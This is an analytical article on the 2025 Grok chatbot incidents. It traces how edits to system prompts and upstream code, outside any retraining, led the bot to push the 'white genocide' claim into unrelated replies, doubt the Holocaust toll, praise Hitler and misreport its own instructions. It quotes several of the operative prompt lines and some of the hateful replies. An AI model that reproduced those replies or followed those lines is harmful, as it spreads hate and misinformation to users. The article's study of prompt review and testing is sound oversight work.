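# Broad changes in chatbot behavior from small system prompt edits: the Grok incidents of 2025

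## How instructions reach Grok's replies on X

Grok is a family of large language models and a chatbot that runs on them. It is made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that is now called SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). Since March 2025, users of X (formerly Twitter) have been able to bring the chatbot into a public conversation by typing "@grok" in a post. Its behavior drew public attention in February, May and July 2025, and each time xAI attributed it to altered instructions rather than retraining. In May the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and in July it praised Hitler.

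Like other developers, xAI tests its models before release. If someone changes only a model's instructions after it has passed, the test results may no longer hold. To tell whether they do, one needs to know what the model receives when it writes a reply and how much of that it also received during the tests.

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. They allow a model to name Lima as the capital of Peru without looking it up. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the operator that the model receives before the user's message. Changing these instructions doesn't change the weights. For example, the line "Response can be up to 750 characters" in xAI's prompt for the bot on X only shortens its answers. The assembled input is everything the model receives for one reply: the system prompt, any text that other software adds, the thread, search results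 and the user's request. Two people who type the same question under different posts therefore give the bot different assembled inputs.

### From a tagged post to a published reply

A user who sees a post about a collapsed bridge might reply "@grok is this true?", and the tag triggers the bot. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 pairs of requests and replies from March to May 2025 and found that users had made 79.8% of the requests inside existing threads. Over half of all requests, like this one, sought information or asked the bot to verify a claim. Because "is this true?" can't be answered without the post it refers to, the software around the model has to fetch that post, and perhaps the posts above it.

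*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the term "scaffolding" for software that arranges what goes into a model and what comes out, often with a template that joins the system prompt, the user's words and material from tools. xAI published several of its templates in May 2025, something few large developers had done, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. A copy in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) includes the template for the bot on X. It opens with a short description of the task and an instruction to be "balanced and neutral", followed by slots for the user's query and a "post analysis", then a list of ten instructions. Several concern form, such as replying in the language of the query, using no markdown formatting and keeping to the character limit. Others go beyond form, including one that describes Grok as "extremely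 skeptical" and forbids blind deference to "mainstream authority or media".

The template has no slot for the thread. Its analysis slot takes text from an earlier step, a "first-pass internet search" whose results, according to the instructions, are not Grok's beliefs. So the bot probably worked in two passes at that time, first reading the post about the bridge and searching for news of it, then writing the public reply from the search results. The template also puts the operator's words and other people's words in one document, separated only by headings.

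A public template does not establish what the model receives on a given day, because code that runs before the model, or "upstream" of it, can add text. For example, the template for Grok's private chat assistant has slots named "dynamic_prompt" and "custom_instructions", which the software fills when it has text for them, and switches that add or drop whole passages on search and memory. For the bot on X, the evidence is the company's own account of July. In *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th, 2025*, xAI (2025) attributed the bot's behavior to an update in an upstream code path, which had appended retired instructions. Instructions added this way have the same form as any others from the operator, and their wording does not mark them as out of date.

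Another reason to treat the public files with caution is that xAI updated them by hand, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out in July 2025. He urged the company to automate the process. Until then, the files were better evidence of what xAI meant to run than of what it was running.

The thread is the part of the input that xAI controls least. Anyone on X can write in it, including people who want the bot to post something foul. xAI acknowledged in its July account that earlier posts in a thread had shaped the bot's replies. Search results also come from outside xAI and can change between requests. A search an hour after a bridge collapses may return only rumors, while a search a day later may return an engineer's report. The bot could then give opposite but reasonable answers to the same question, even with the same weights and system prompt.

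After the software assembles the input, the model generates a reply piece by piece. It typically picks each word or fragment at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights and the input, so the same input can produce different replies. A filter may then check the text before it goes out. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a statement that xAI posted through Grok's account on 8 July 2025, saying it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests a check between the model and publication, but the post did not describe a mechanism, and xAI could also have meant a new line in the system prompt.

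Bobek and colleagues measured a median of 2.68 minutes between a request and Grok's published reply, which leaves little time for a person to review each one. xAI said its technical staff monitor Grok, with help from users who report problems. The median reply in the sample had only 44 views and no likes, so a fault could appear in many threads before any single reply attracted attention. A published reply also becomes part of the thread, so if someone tags Grok again further down, it may receive that reply as input.

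### What can change while the weights stay the same

New weights require a training run, which usually takes weeks or months for a large model, including preparation and testing. Everything else between a user's tag and Grok's reply can change faster.

| Part | Who determines it | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | xAI's staff | Minutes to hours, the time needed to edit and deploy a text file |
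| Text from upstream code | xAI's engineers | With any software release or change of settings |
| Thread | Anyone who posts in it | With every new post |
| Search results | Authors of web pages and posts, and the search tool's ranking | Between one request and the next |
| User's request | The person who tags the bot | With every request |
| Output filter | xAI's engineers | With any software release or change of settings |
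| Model weights | xAI, through training | Usually weeks or months |

In July 2025, users found that a new model, Grok 4, was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered contested questions. xAI changed the system prompt within days, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that a fix to the underlying model was still "in the works". This speed makes the system prompt attractive to an operator under pressure, but it is also a risk because a harmful line can go live just as quickly.

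A non-weight update changes a deployed system without changing the model's weights. It may alter the prompt, the tools or the surrounding code. Ezell and colleagues describe a harmless case from September 2024, when Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, added a passage to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt about news from after the model's training data ended. Claude was to stop calling such reports unverified and simply tell the user its cutoff date. Replacing the search tool would also be a non-weight update, as would an update to upstream code that its engineers never expected to affect the prompt.

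A model with weights *w* gives a reply *y* to an assembled input *x* with probability *p*(*y* | *w*, *x*). A safety test runs the model on a set of inputs and counts how often the reply is unacceptable. If each input includes the system prompt, editing the prompt changes every *x* in the set but leaves *w* unchanged. The old failure rate is still correct for the old combination of weights and prompt. It may also be a good estimate for the new combination, but someone has to show that, and the unchanged weights don't show it.

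xAI's own procedure already reflects the point in part. By its July account, the company tests a new model by itself first. It then connects the model to the bot and tests the two together, with the bot's "specialized system prompt" and tools, against the range of personalities that the bot meets on X. A later edit to the prompt leaves the results for the model alone standing and puts the results for the complete bot in doubt. The detailed steps that xAI listed begin with a new version of the model, however. For other changes to the bot it referred to "standard procedures" and did not spell out which tests they include.

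Repeating every test after every edit would be slow and expensive, and for many edits unnecessary. A scoped re-evaluation repeats only the tests that cover behavior the edit is expected to affect, so it depends on predicting what the edit won't change. For example, if xAI raised the bot's limit from 750 characters to 900, it could check length and layout, and perhaps whether longer replies contain more factual errors, without repeating its tests on help with weapons.

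Some changes are unscoped, meaning that nobody can show in advance which behaviors they will leave unaffected. The line about extreme skepticism toward mainstream authority is an example, because it names no subject and applies to every reply the bot writes. Bobek and colleagues classified 38.0% of the exchanges in their sample as touching on politics, 21.8% on science and 8.7% on health, with some exchanges in more than one category. Adding or removing the line could alter answers about vaccines, elections, wars or the moon landings, and a tester who checked only politics could not rule out changes elsewhere. The evidence on how models apply a general instruction to particular subjects is mixed enough to need separate treatment.

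A regression is a loss of performance or safety after an update, such as when a bot that used to refuse to insult people by name starts insulting them. A replay test checks for regressions by putting the same questions to a model under different saved versions of its system prompt. An ablation removes one part of the input, such as a single line of the prompt, to measure its effect.

### The bot, the app and the developer interface

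"Grok" can mean several products, and a result for one may not apply to another. xAI describes its public repository as holding prompts for "our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". The assistant is a private chat on the web and in mobile apps, and the bot is the public account that answers posts. (Grok Bot, an agent product that xAI launched in August 2026, is a separate product.) The assistant and the bot can run on the same family of models, but their instructions differ considerably in the May 2025 files. The assistant's template had options for remembering earlier conversations and for replying in a style the user specified, and the bot's template had neither. The line about extreme skepticism was only in the bot's template, not the assistant's, so testing the assistant would not have revealed its effects. A third template, for a button on X that explains a post, instructed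 the model to give "truthful and based insights" in a few bullet points ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid of disapproval).

Instructions also vary within the private app. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, lists modes that change the chatbot's behavior, tone and limits on content, including a voice mode for children and modes called conspiracy, unhinged and therapist. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, the prompts behind several of these characters became visible on Grok's website, and the conspiracy character was instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. The bot on X was instructed to be balanced and neutral. Neither shows what the model is "really" like more than the other does, since each is what the model produces from a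 particular input.

The developer interface, or API, lets outside programmers send text to a Grok model from their own software. They can write their own system prompt, and Ezell and colleagues note that a model used this way may have no system prompt at all. The interface is the easiest way for outside researchers to put thousands of questions to a model, but their tests leave out the bot's thread, templates and upstream code unless they rebuild them. xAI said the July fault affected no other service that relied on a Grok model. If that is right, someone who tested the same model through the developer interface on 8 July, while the bot was posting antisemitic replies on X, would have found nothing unusual.

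## The edits of February and May 2025

### February: leaving out sources about Musk and Trump

Grok 3 came out in the week of 17 February 2025, and within days users were posting answers that embarrassed xAI. When asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok put Donald Trump first. When asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Trump and Elon Musk. xAI responded to the death penalty answers by adding a line to the system prompt that kept Grok from commenting on the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). In *Grok Grok* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the patch because it fitted the exact question then going around on X, and slight rewordings got past it.

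The misinformation answers led to the edit that made the news. Grok 3 had a setting called "Think", which displayed the model's chain of thought, the text it generates before its answer. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users who asked the misinformation question with this setting on saw the model refer to an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". One user asked the chatbot to print every instruction it followed when finding sources for the question, and eWeek reported that the list included the same line. The line was apparently among the search instructions, so someone who read only the finished answer could not tell that sources were missing.

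TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) describes one successful attempt to replicate the behavior. By Sunday morning, Grok 3 was mentioning Trump again.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed the edit that day. He wrote that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk had no part in the edit, and that xAI reverted the line as soon as users pointed it out. Because a chatbot can invent instructions when someone asks for them, Babuschkin's confirmation is important evidence that the line Grok printed was real.

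It is less clear how the line got past xAI's checks. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, former xAI engineer Benjamin De Kraker publicly asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. The Decoder wrote that reviewers had reportedly missed the line before a larger update went live. Both accounts may be true, if the employee consulted nobody and reviewers then overlooked that one sentence in the larger update. Mowshowitz rejected the explanation about culture, arguing that a company shouldn't let a newcomer push a new system prompt alone, however much of its culture that person has absorbed.

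Babuschkin took the discovery as a sign that the system worked, since xAI left its prompts open to inspection. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", he wrote in a post that Willison later noted was gone from X. The prompt did contain an instruction never to reveal it, which Babuschkin said was there because Grok otherwise brought up its instructions too often.

In April, after the line had been removed, The Decoder put the misinformation question to Grok 2 and Grok 3 again. Both now answered that nobody could identify the largest source, even when the question was rephrased. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests further training or an adjustment to the model's output probabilities as possible causes. Different search results might also have contributed, and an outlet's own queries aren't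 enough to distinguish these possibilities.

### 14 May: South Africa in unrelated replies

"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people. Its South African version concerns attacks on white farmers. Police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most are robberies, as Nolan and Smith (2025) explained in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*. The theory's supporters often cite "Kill the Boer", a song from the struggle against apartheid. The subject was already in the news the week of the incident because the first white South Africans had arrived in the United States under a new refugee program. On 13 May Musk shared a video of roadside crosses, each supposedly representing a murdered white farmer. Users asked the Grok bot on X whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers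 of any race.

According to xAI, someone changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time. That day a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. The bot answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then abruptly began discussing whether white genocide in South Africa was real. Another user asked it to explain a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game *Fortnite*. The bot did so (drop your weapons, build a base with your squad), then added remarks on "Kill the Boer". It also brought up South Africa in replies about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the difficulty of replacing enterprise software. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* describes the bot doing the same under a video of a kitten playing with water in a sink.

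In most of these examples, the bot addressed the question before changing the subject. The added passages were also more hedged than the headlines suggested. The HBO reply mentioned that courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime, then said it was "skeptical of both narratives". That stops short of simple endorsement, but it still misleads by presenting a debunked claim as an open question. When users told the bot that it was off topic, it apologized and went straight back to South Africa. This would be expected if the instruction was part of the input for every reply, since an apology in the thread would not remove it.

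The episode lasted "a few hours" on Wednesday 14 May, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also reports that the replies stopped within hours and that many were then deleted. By Thursday Grok was calling the claim of white genocide "widely debunked". xAI said it had reversed the change but did not say when. Because of the deletions, most of the surviving evidence is screenshots, and people share the strange replies rather than the ordinary ones. Nobody outside xAI can say what proportion of Grok's replies that day mentioned South Africa. CNBC reproduced the behavior while it lasted, so the screenshots can't all be fakes.

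### What xAI disclosed and what remains unknown

xAI explained itself late on Thursday, in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces in full. An "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the response bot on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of the company's policies and values. Whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes.

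xAI's account gives the time, the product and the kind of change. The company did not publish the text of the instruction, name the person responsible or explain how that person got around the review. Several reporters suspected Musk because of his interest in the subject and the bot's answer about the crosses the day before. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* discussed that suspicion at length but acknowledged that there was no proof.

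The most detailed version of the missing text comes from Grok itself. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, posted an exchange in which the chatbot gave what it called its "verbatim" instructions. They required it to accept the narrative of white genocide as real, acknowledge that the issue was complex, and reflect this perspective in its replies "even if the query is unrelated". They also called for skepticism toward "mainstream narratives that dismiss these claims", a line that the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* also quotes.

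This text closely fits the replies, including their hedging, but it would fit them just as well if the model had composed it afterward to explain them. The bot could search X, where thousands of people were discussing its behavior. Landymore reports in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that in one such exchange it cited users' posts and press reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. Tufekci herself warned that the text might be a hallucination, something the model made up.

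The bot's other explanations contradict this one and each other. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes a reply about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which the bot said, without being asked, that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it answered no when CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea. A reader of the newsletter The Present Age posted a later answer in which the bot attributed its behavior to "an over-weighted subset of training data" and denied any directive. After xAI's statement, the bot attributed it to "some rogue employee", although xAI had not written that an employee made the change. xAI confirmed what the chatbot had printed in February but has never done so for May, so the chatbot's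 account of the May edit is weak evidence.

The location of the instruction is also disputed. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, guessed in an interview with 404 Media that xAI was putting a block of text in front of whatever users sent. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought it more likely that the instruction had gone to a separate model that searches the web and X and passes a "Post Analysis" to the model that writes the reply. The bot had referred to such an analysis several times, and its published template has a slot for one. On Fraser's theory, the model that wrote the replies received an analysis that kept mentioning South Africa but never received the instruction itself, so asking it for its system prompt would not have revealed the instruction. xAI's phrase "the Grok response bot's prompt" does not rule out Fraser's theory, since both steps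 have prompts.

### An attempt to reproduce the behavior

When the original text of a prompt edit is unavailable, researchers can still test similar wording. *Grok's MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows how Generative AI can be Weaponized* (Foulds, Feldman and Pan, 2025) describes independent researchers who did this. They placed an instruction before users' prompts, with wording such as "always regard the claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true" and a request to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". The model then produced responses similar to those of 14 May.

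The experiment shows that a sentence or two of instruction, with no new training, can produce replies of this kind, which makes xAI's explanation plausible. It can't show that xAI's bot received those words, or that they reached it by that route, because the researchers wrote the instruction after seeing the replies they wanted to explain. The article, written for a general audience, does not identify the model, give the number of questions, or report a comparison with the same questions asked without the instruction. It also does not report how often the replies strayed from the question, so it gives no estimate of how strong the effect was.

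### The reply about the Holocaust

On 15 May the bot gave another answer that drew wide attention. When asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed, it attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream" sources and expressed skepticism because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Extensive historical evidence supports the figure.

Sources disagree on whether the edit of 14 May caused this reply. On 19 May The Decoder noted that xAI had not said it did. Two days later it suggested that the reply might be a side effect of the edit, with the model extending a general skepticism of mainstream narratives from South Africa to the Holocaust. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI attributed the reply to the same unauthorized change, but quotes no statement from xAI saying so. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok,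 started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also includes this reply under xAI's explanation.

The side-effect theory relies on the text Tufekci posted, but that text only calls for skepticism toward narratives that dismiss *these* claims, the ones about South Africa. Also, if the South Africa replies stopped on Wednesday because xAI had removed the instruction, it could not have affected an answer about the Holocaust on Thursday. The line about extreme skepticism in the bot's published template is another possible cause, since it alone could lead a model to doubt a "mainstream" death toll. However, by 21 May the bot was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, which suggests that something temporary was involved or that the reply was a rare one. One reply is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations. A replay test could provide that evidence,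 but it would require the version of the prompt that xAI has not released.

### The two edits compared

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Private Grok assistant | Grok bot on X |
| Wording | Confirmed by Babuschkin | Never published |
| What it asked for | Ignoring certain sources | A specific response on a political topic |
| Questions affected | Who spreads misinformation | Baseball, television, software, kittens and many others |
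| How users noticed | From the chain of thought and a printed list of instructions | From ordinary replies |
| How it passed review | An employee asked nobody, and reviewers reportedly missed it | Someone circumvented the review |

Each edit named a narrow topic, but only the May instruction is known to have affected replies on other topics. This may be partly because the February line mattered only when a search returned sources of the kind it described, whereas the May instruction asked for a remark about South Africa, which can go into any reply.

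Nobody outside xAI has seen the wording of the May instruction, so it is unclear how surprising the replies were. If the instruction included "even if the query is unrelated", the model roughly followed it, and anyone who read that line beforehand could have predicted the reply to the kitten video. If the instruction only told the model what position to take on South Africa, the model brought that position into subjects the instruction did not mention, which is much harder to predict from reading it. The researchers' sample wording slightly favors the second reading because it has no clause about unrelated questions. But it does contain the word "always", which a model might take as a demand to bring up the subject every time.

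### The remedies xAI promised

xAI announced its remedies in the same statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could review every change and comment on it. It would add "checks and measures" so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, though it did not specify them. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock and respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed. By 19 May the prompts were on GitHub.

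## The July 2025 update that restored old instructions

In July 2025 xAI changed the bot's instructions twice in about 31 hours. On Sunday 6 July it published a rewritten system prompt on GitHub. Late on Monday 7 July it updated upstream code. According to xAI, this update unintentionally added eleven lines of retired instructions to the model's input. Only the first change was public when the bot praised Hitler on Tuesday, so early reports such as NPR's attributed the replies to the rewritten prompt. xAI disclosed the second change on 12 July and called it the root cause.

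### The prompt edit of 6 July

Musk had been complaining about Grok's answers for weeks. On 17 June, after it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly, he called the answer a "major fail" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" (Saeedy, 2025, *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*). Four days later he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that the replies included the claim that Michelle Obama is a man. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

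The new prompt appeared on GitHub at 4:01 PM Pacific time on Sunday, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. For queries about current events, subjective claims or statistics, it instructed Grok to do a "deep analysis" of sources from all parties and to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It also told Grok not to avoid "claims which are politically incorrect" if they were "well substantiated", and not to mention its instructions or tools unless a user asked directly.

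These lines went further than the ones they replaced. The May prompt warned against blind deference to the media, but the model could still conclude that a newspaper was right. The July prompt gave it a conclusion in advance, at least about opinions. The words "well substantiated" were still a safeguard, but the model had to decide what counted as substantiation, and it could find someone on X who agreed with almost any claim.

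xAI reportedly took lines out as well. Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, quotes an X user, Wyatt Walls, who wrote on the day of the antisemitic replies that a much larger change two days earlier had removed lines about being cautious with X posts and web search results. Walls's post does not list them. The May template contained at least one caution of this kind, the statement that search results are not Grok's beliefs. Without such a line, the model has less reason to treat a stranger's post as a claim to check.

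The GitHub timestamp shows when xAI published the prompt, but the bot may have started using it earlier or later, since staff updated the public files by hand. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, dated the change to Monday. But some replies suggest an earlier start. Between Musk's announcement on Friday and the publication on Sunday, the bot told a user that complaints about ideological themes in Hollywood films were "substantiated by extensive critiques". When another user asked whether a particular group was behind the themes, it named "Jewish executives" and again used the word "substantiate". The word may have come from the new prompt, already in use but not yet public. But the word is common, and two replies in one thread are weak evidence.

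Whatever their exact date, the Hollywood replies came before the code update of 7 July, so that update can't have caused them. They also aren't evidence that the bot had simply adopted Musk's politics, because that same weekend it wrote that Trump and Musk's cuts to weather services had contributed to deaths in the Texas floods.

### Sixteen hours on 7 and 8 July

The code update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday. xAI blamed "deprecated" code, meaning code that developers have retired but not yet deleted. The update triggered this code, which appended old instructions to the bot's input. In *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, Lawler points out that these instructions were separate from the lines published the day before. If the published prompt was also in use that night, the model received both sets together.

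| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok |
| 4 to 6 July | The bot repeats antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood |
| Sunday 6 July, 4:01 PM | xAI publishes the rewritten prompt |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | The upstream code update goes live |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI's staff notice the replies and begin to investigate |
| Tuesday, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X |
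| Tuesday, about 4 PM | Grok's account says that xAI is removing the posts |
| Tuesday night | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt |
| Saturday 12 July | xAI publishes its explanation |

The best-known replies concern an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". Czopek describes it as a troll account. On Tuesday Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. NPR found what appears to be the video the screenshot came from, posted on TikTok in 2021, and the woman in it seems to have no connection to the account.

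CBS News reports that when several users asked the bot what it meant, it answered that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". Another user asked which twentieth-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and the bot named Hitler. Asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. Other users got it to explain how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney, and assault him. Stancil told Saeedy that there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts.

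As in May, nobody outside xAI can say what share of the bot's replies were like this. Fourteen senators and two members of the House wrote in a U.S. Senate letter to Musk (2025) that the bot had repeated a trope that neo-Nazis use to dehumanize Jews over 100 times in an hour. The letter does not name the trope or the source of the count. The trope may be "every damn time", since Axios quoted Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council as saying the bot had used that phrase hundreds of times. He added that this was not new behavior and blamed the prompts of "a few days ago", so his count may include replies from before the code update.

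Screenshots of single replies are even weaker evidence, because a post can contain text that the model receives but human readers can't see. Mowshowitz warned that any given reply might have depended on such hidden instructions. But hidden instructions can't explain the whole episode, since xAI has confirmed that the bot's behavior changed.

xAI's staff noticed the replies on Tuesday morning and disabled the bot in mid-afternoon, so at least three hours passed between the two. The shutdown may have happened in stages. NPR observed that the bot first stopped giving text answers and generated only images, then stopped those too. KEYT, a California television station, reported that users could still talk to Grok in its private tab.

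The first explanations didn't mention a code update. Shortly before the shutdown, the bot called its earlier posts an error "from an earlier model iteration", which doesn't match anything xAI has since disclosed. The statement about an hour later referred to improving the model's training. On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company didn't attribute the replies to the upstream update until Saturday, when it also said that the language model itself was not at fault.

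### What the old instructions required

xAI published the appended text as six general instructions and five more under the heading "Formatting". They fall into five groups by function.

| Function | What the appended lines required |
|---|---|
| Tone | Be "maximally based and truth seeking", with jokes where appropriate; tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct" |
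| Skepticism of authority | Be "extremely skeptical" and do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media |
| Mirroring the post | Understand the post's tone, context and language, and reflect them; reply in the same language |
| Engagement | Reply like a human and keep it engaging; don't repeat the post; avoid obvious remarks and simple reactions; mention any related news, backstory or world event |
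| Format and limits | Give no links or citations; mark guesses as uncertain and give reasons; promise users no actions |

The old line about political correctness resembles the one xAI had published on Sunday, but Sunday's line permitted politically incorrect claims only if evidence supported them. The old line had no such condition, and it permitted the bot to offend politically correct people. A model given both could follow Sunday's line by citing crime statistics that some readers dislike, and the old line by mocking those readers.

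The effect of the mirroring lines depends on the thread. A bot that reflects a post's tone will answer a joke about a cat with another joke and a question about tax forms with a plain answer. If someone sneers at Jewish surnames, a bot following the same lines would sneer too. Someone who tested the lines only on ordinary posts would see a chattier bot and might well approve.

The requirement to mention related news may also have contributed to the Steinberg reply, in which the bot connected an old video with that week's floods. xAI did not name this line as a cause, and the screenshot or the user's question could have supplied the connection. Under another appended line, the bot was supposed to say when it was guessing, but it identified the woman in the quoted reply without any hedge, so it evidently didn't follow every line equally. The old text also forbade links and citations, so readers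 had no source to check.

The origin of the set is unclear. The sentences about extreme skepticism match word for word the prompt xAI put on GitHub on 16 May. The sentence about political correctness doesn't appear in any published version of the prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025). Perhaps the set came from before May, when xAI began publishing its prompts, and the skeptical sentences stayed in use longer. It could equally have been a version xAI never published. Either way, someone who had read every version on GitHub would not have known that the bot could receive this text.

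### The three lines that xAI blamed

To find out which lines mattered, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments", and it identified three "operative" lines:

- the one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct
- the one about understanding the post's tone, context and language and reflecting them
- the one about replying like a human and keeping the reply engaging, without repeating the post

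The last two instructions were under the heading "Formatting". A reviewer looking for dangerous instructions would probably have started with the general ones and treated the rest as layout.

xAI described three effects but did not assign one to each line. The first was that the bot set aside its "core values" to make a reply engaging, and so gave "unethical or controversial opinions". The line about engagement is the obvious source of this, and the line about political correctness may have influenced which opinions the bot chose. The second effect was that the bot reinforced leanings that users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread. This could come from the instruction to reflect the post, from the instruction to be engaging, or from both. xAI connected only the third effect to a specific line: the instruction on tone and context made the bot put consistency with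 earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

By this account, the restored lines shaped how Grok replied, but much of what it said came from the thread. The historian Angus Johnston, quoted in TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025), objected that one widely shared reply came in a thread with no earlier bigotry.

xAI published no failure rates for its ablations, none of the test prompts and no sample sizes, so "operative" could describe a large effect or a small one. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 test replies were hateful with all eleven lines in place, and 5 of 1,000 without the line about tone. That would be strong evidence against the line. With 6 hateful replies against 5, the difference could easily be chance, because the model picks its words partly at random.

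How the company removed the lines also matters. The simplest ablation removes one line at a time and measures *r*(all eleven) − *r*(all eleven except line *i*), where *r*(*S*) is the rate of unacceptable replies when the input contains the set of lines *S*. This can miss a harmful line if another line has the same effect. For example, if the instruction to reflect the tone and the instruction to sound human each made the bot imitate a hateful thread, deleting either one alone would change little, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither was responsible. If two lines do harm only in combination, deleting either one stops the bad replies, so a tester could blame both, though each may be harmless in a prompt that lacks the other. Testing pairs of lines, or adding lines one at a time to a clean prompt, would distinguish these cases. xAI has not said whether it did either.

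xAI also didn't say whether the lines added on Sunday were in the prompt during these experiments, or whether it tried removing them. Its explanation doesn't mention Sunday's edit, even though xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the night of the shutdown. The line soon returned with a stricter demand for evidence, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

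Anyone who wants to repeat the ablations also faces a small problem with the text. The line about political correctness begins "You tell like it is" in xAI's list of appended instructions, but "You tell it like it is" in its list of operative lines. TechCrunch quotes the first version and Willison copied the second, so the mismatch is in xAI's own posts. xAI also put "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks, as if it came from the instructions, though the list has no such phrase. The missing "it" probably makes little difference to the model, but at least one of xAI's quotations is not exactly what the bot received.

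### Testing before the update and repairs after it

Before release, xAI tests a new model by itself for "raw intelligence and general hygiene", terms it did not define. It then tests the model in the complete bot for "truthfulness and behavior", partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad replies.

The 7 July update did not involve a new model, however, and xAI did not say whether it ran any of these tests on the updated code, so it is unclear whether the tests missed the problem or were never run on that code. Tests run before the update could not have revealed the problem, because the bot's input did not yet contain the old lines.

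The remedies xAI promised in May did not prevent this failure. One was a check to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. But the July change was to code, so a reviewer comparing the old and new prompt files would have found no difference. xAI had also promised a team to monitor the bot around the clock. In its account, the company did not explain why staff first noticed the replies in the morning, although the update had gone live at 11 the night before.

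After finding the cause, xAI deleted the appended instructions and removed the deprecated code. It also said it "refactored the entire system", meaning it reorganized the software in a way meant to leave its behavior unchanged. Deleting the instructions stops those eleven lines from coming back, and removing the code that inserted them also guards against other leftover text. Like the update that had caused the trouble, the refactoring did not change the model's weights, but it was a much larger update.

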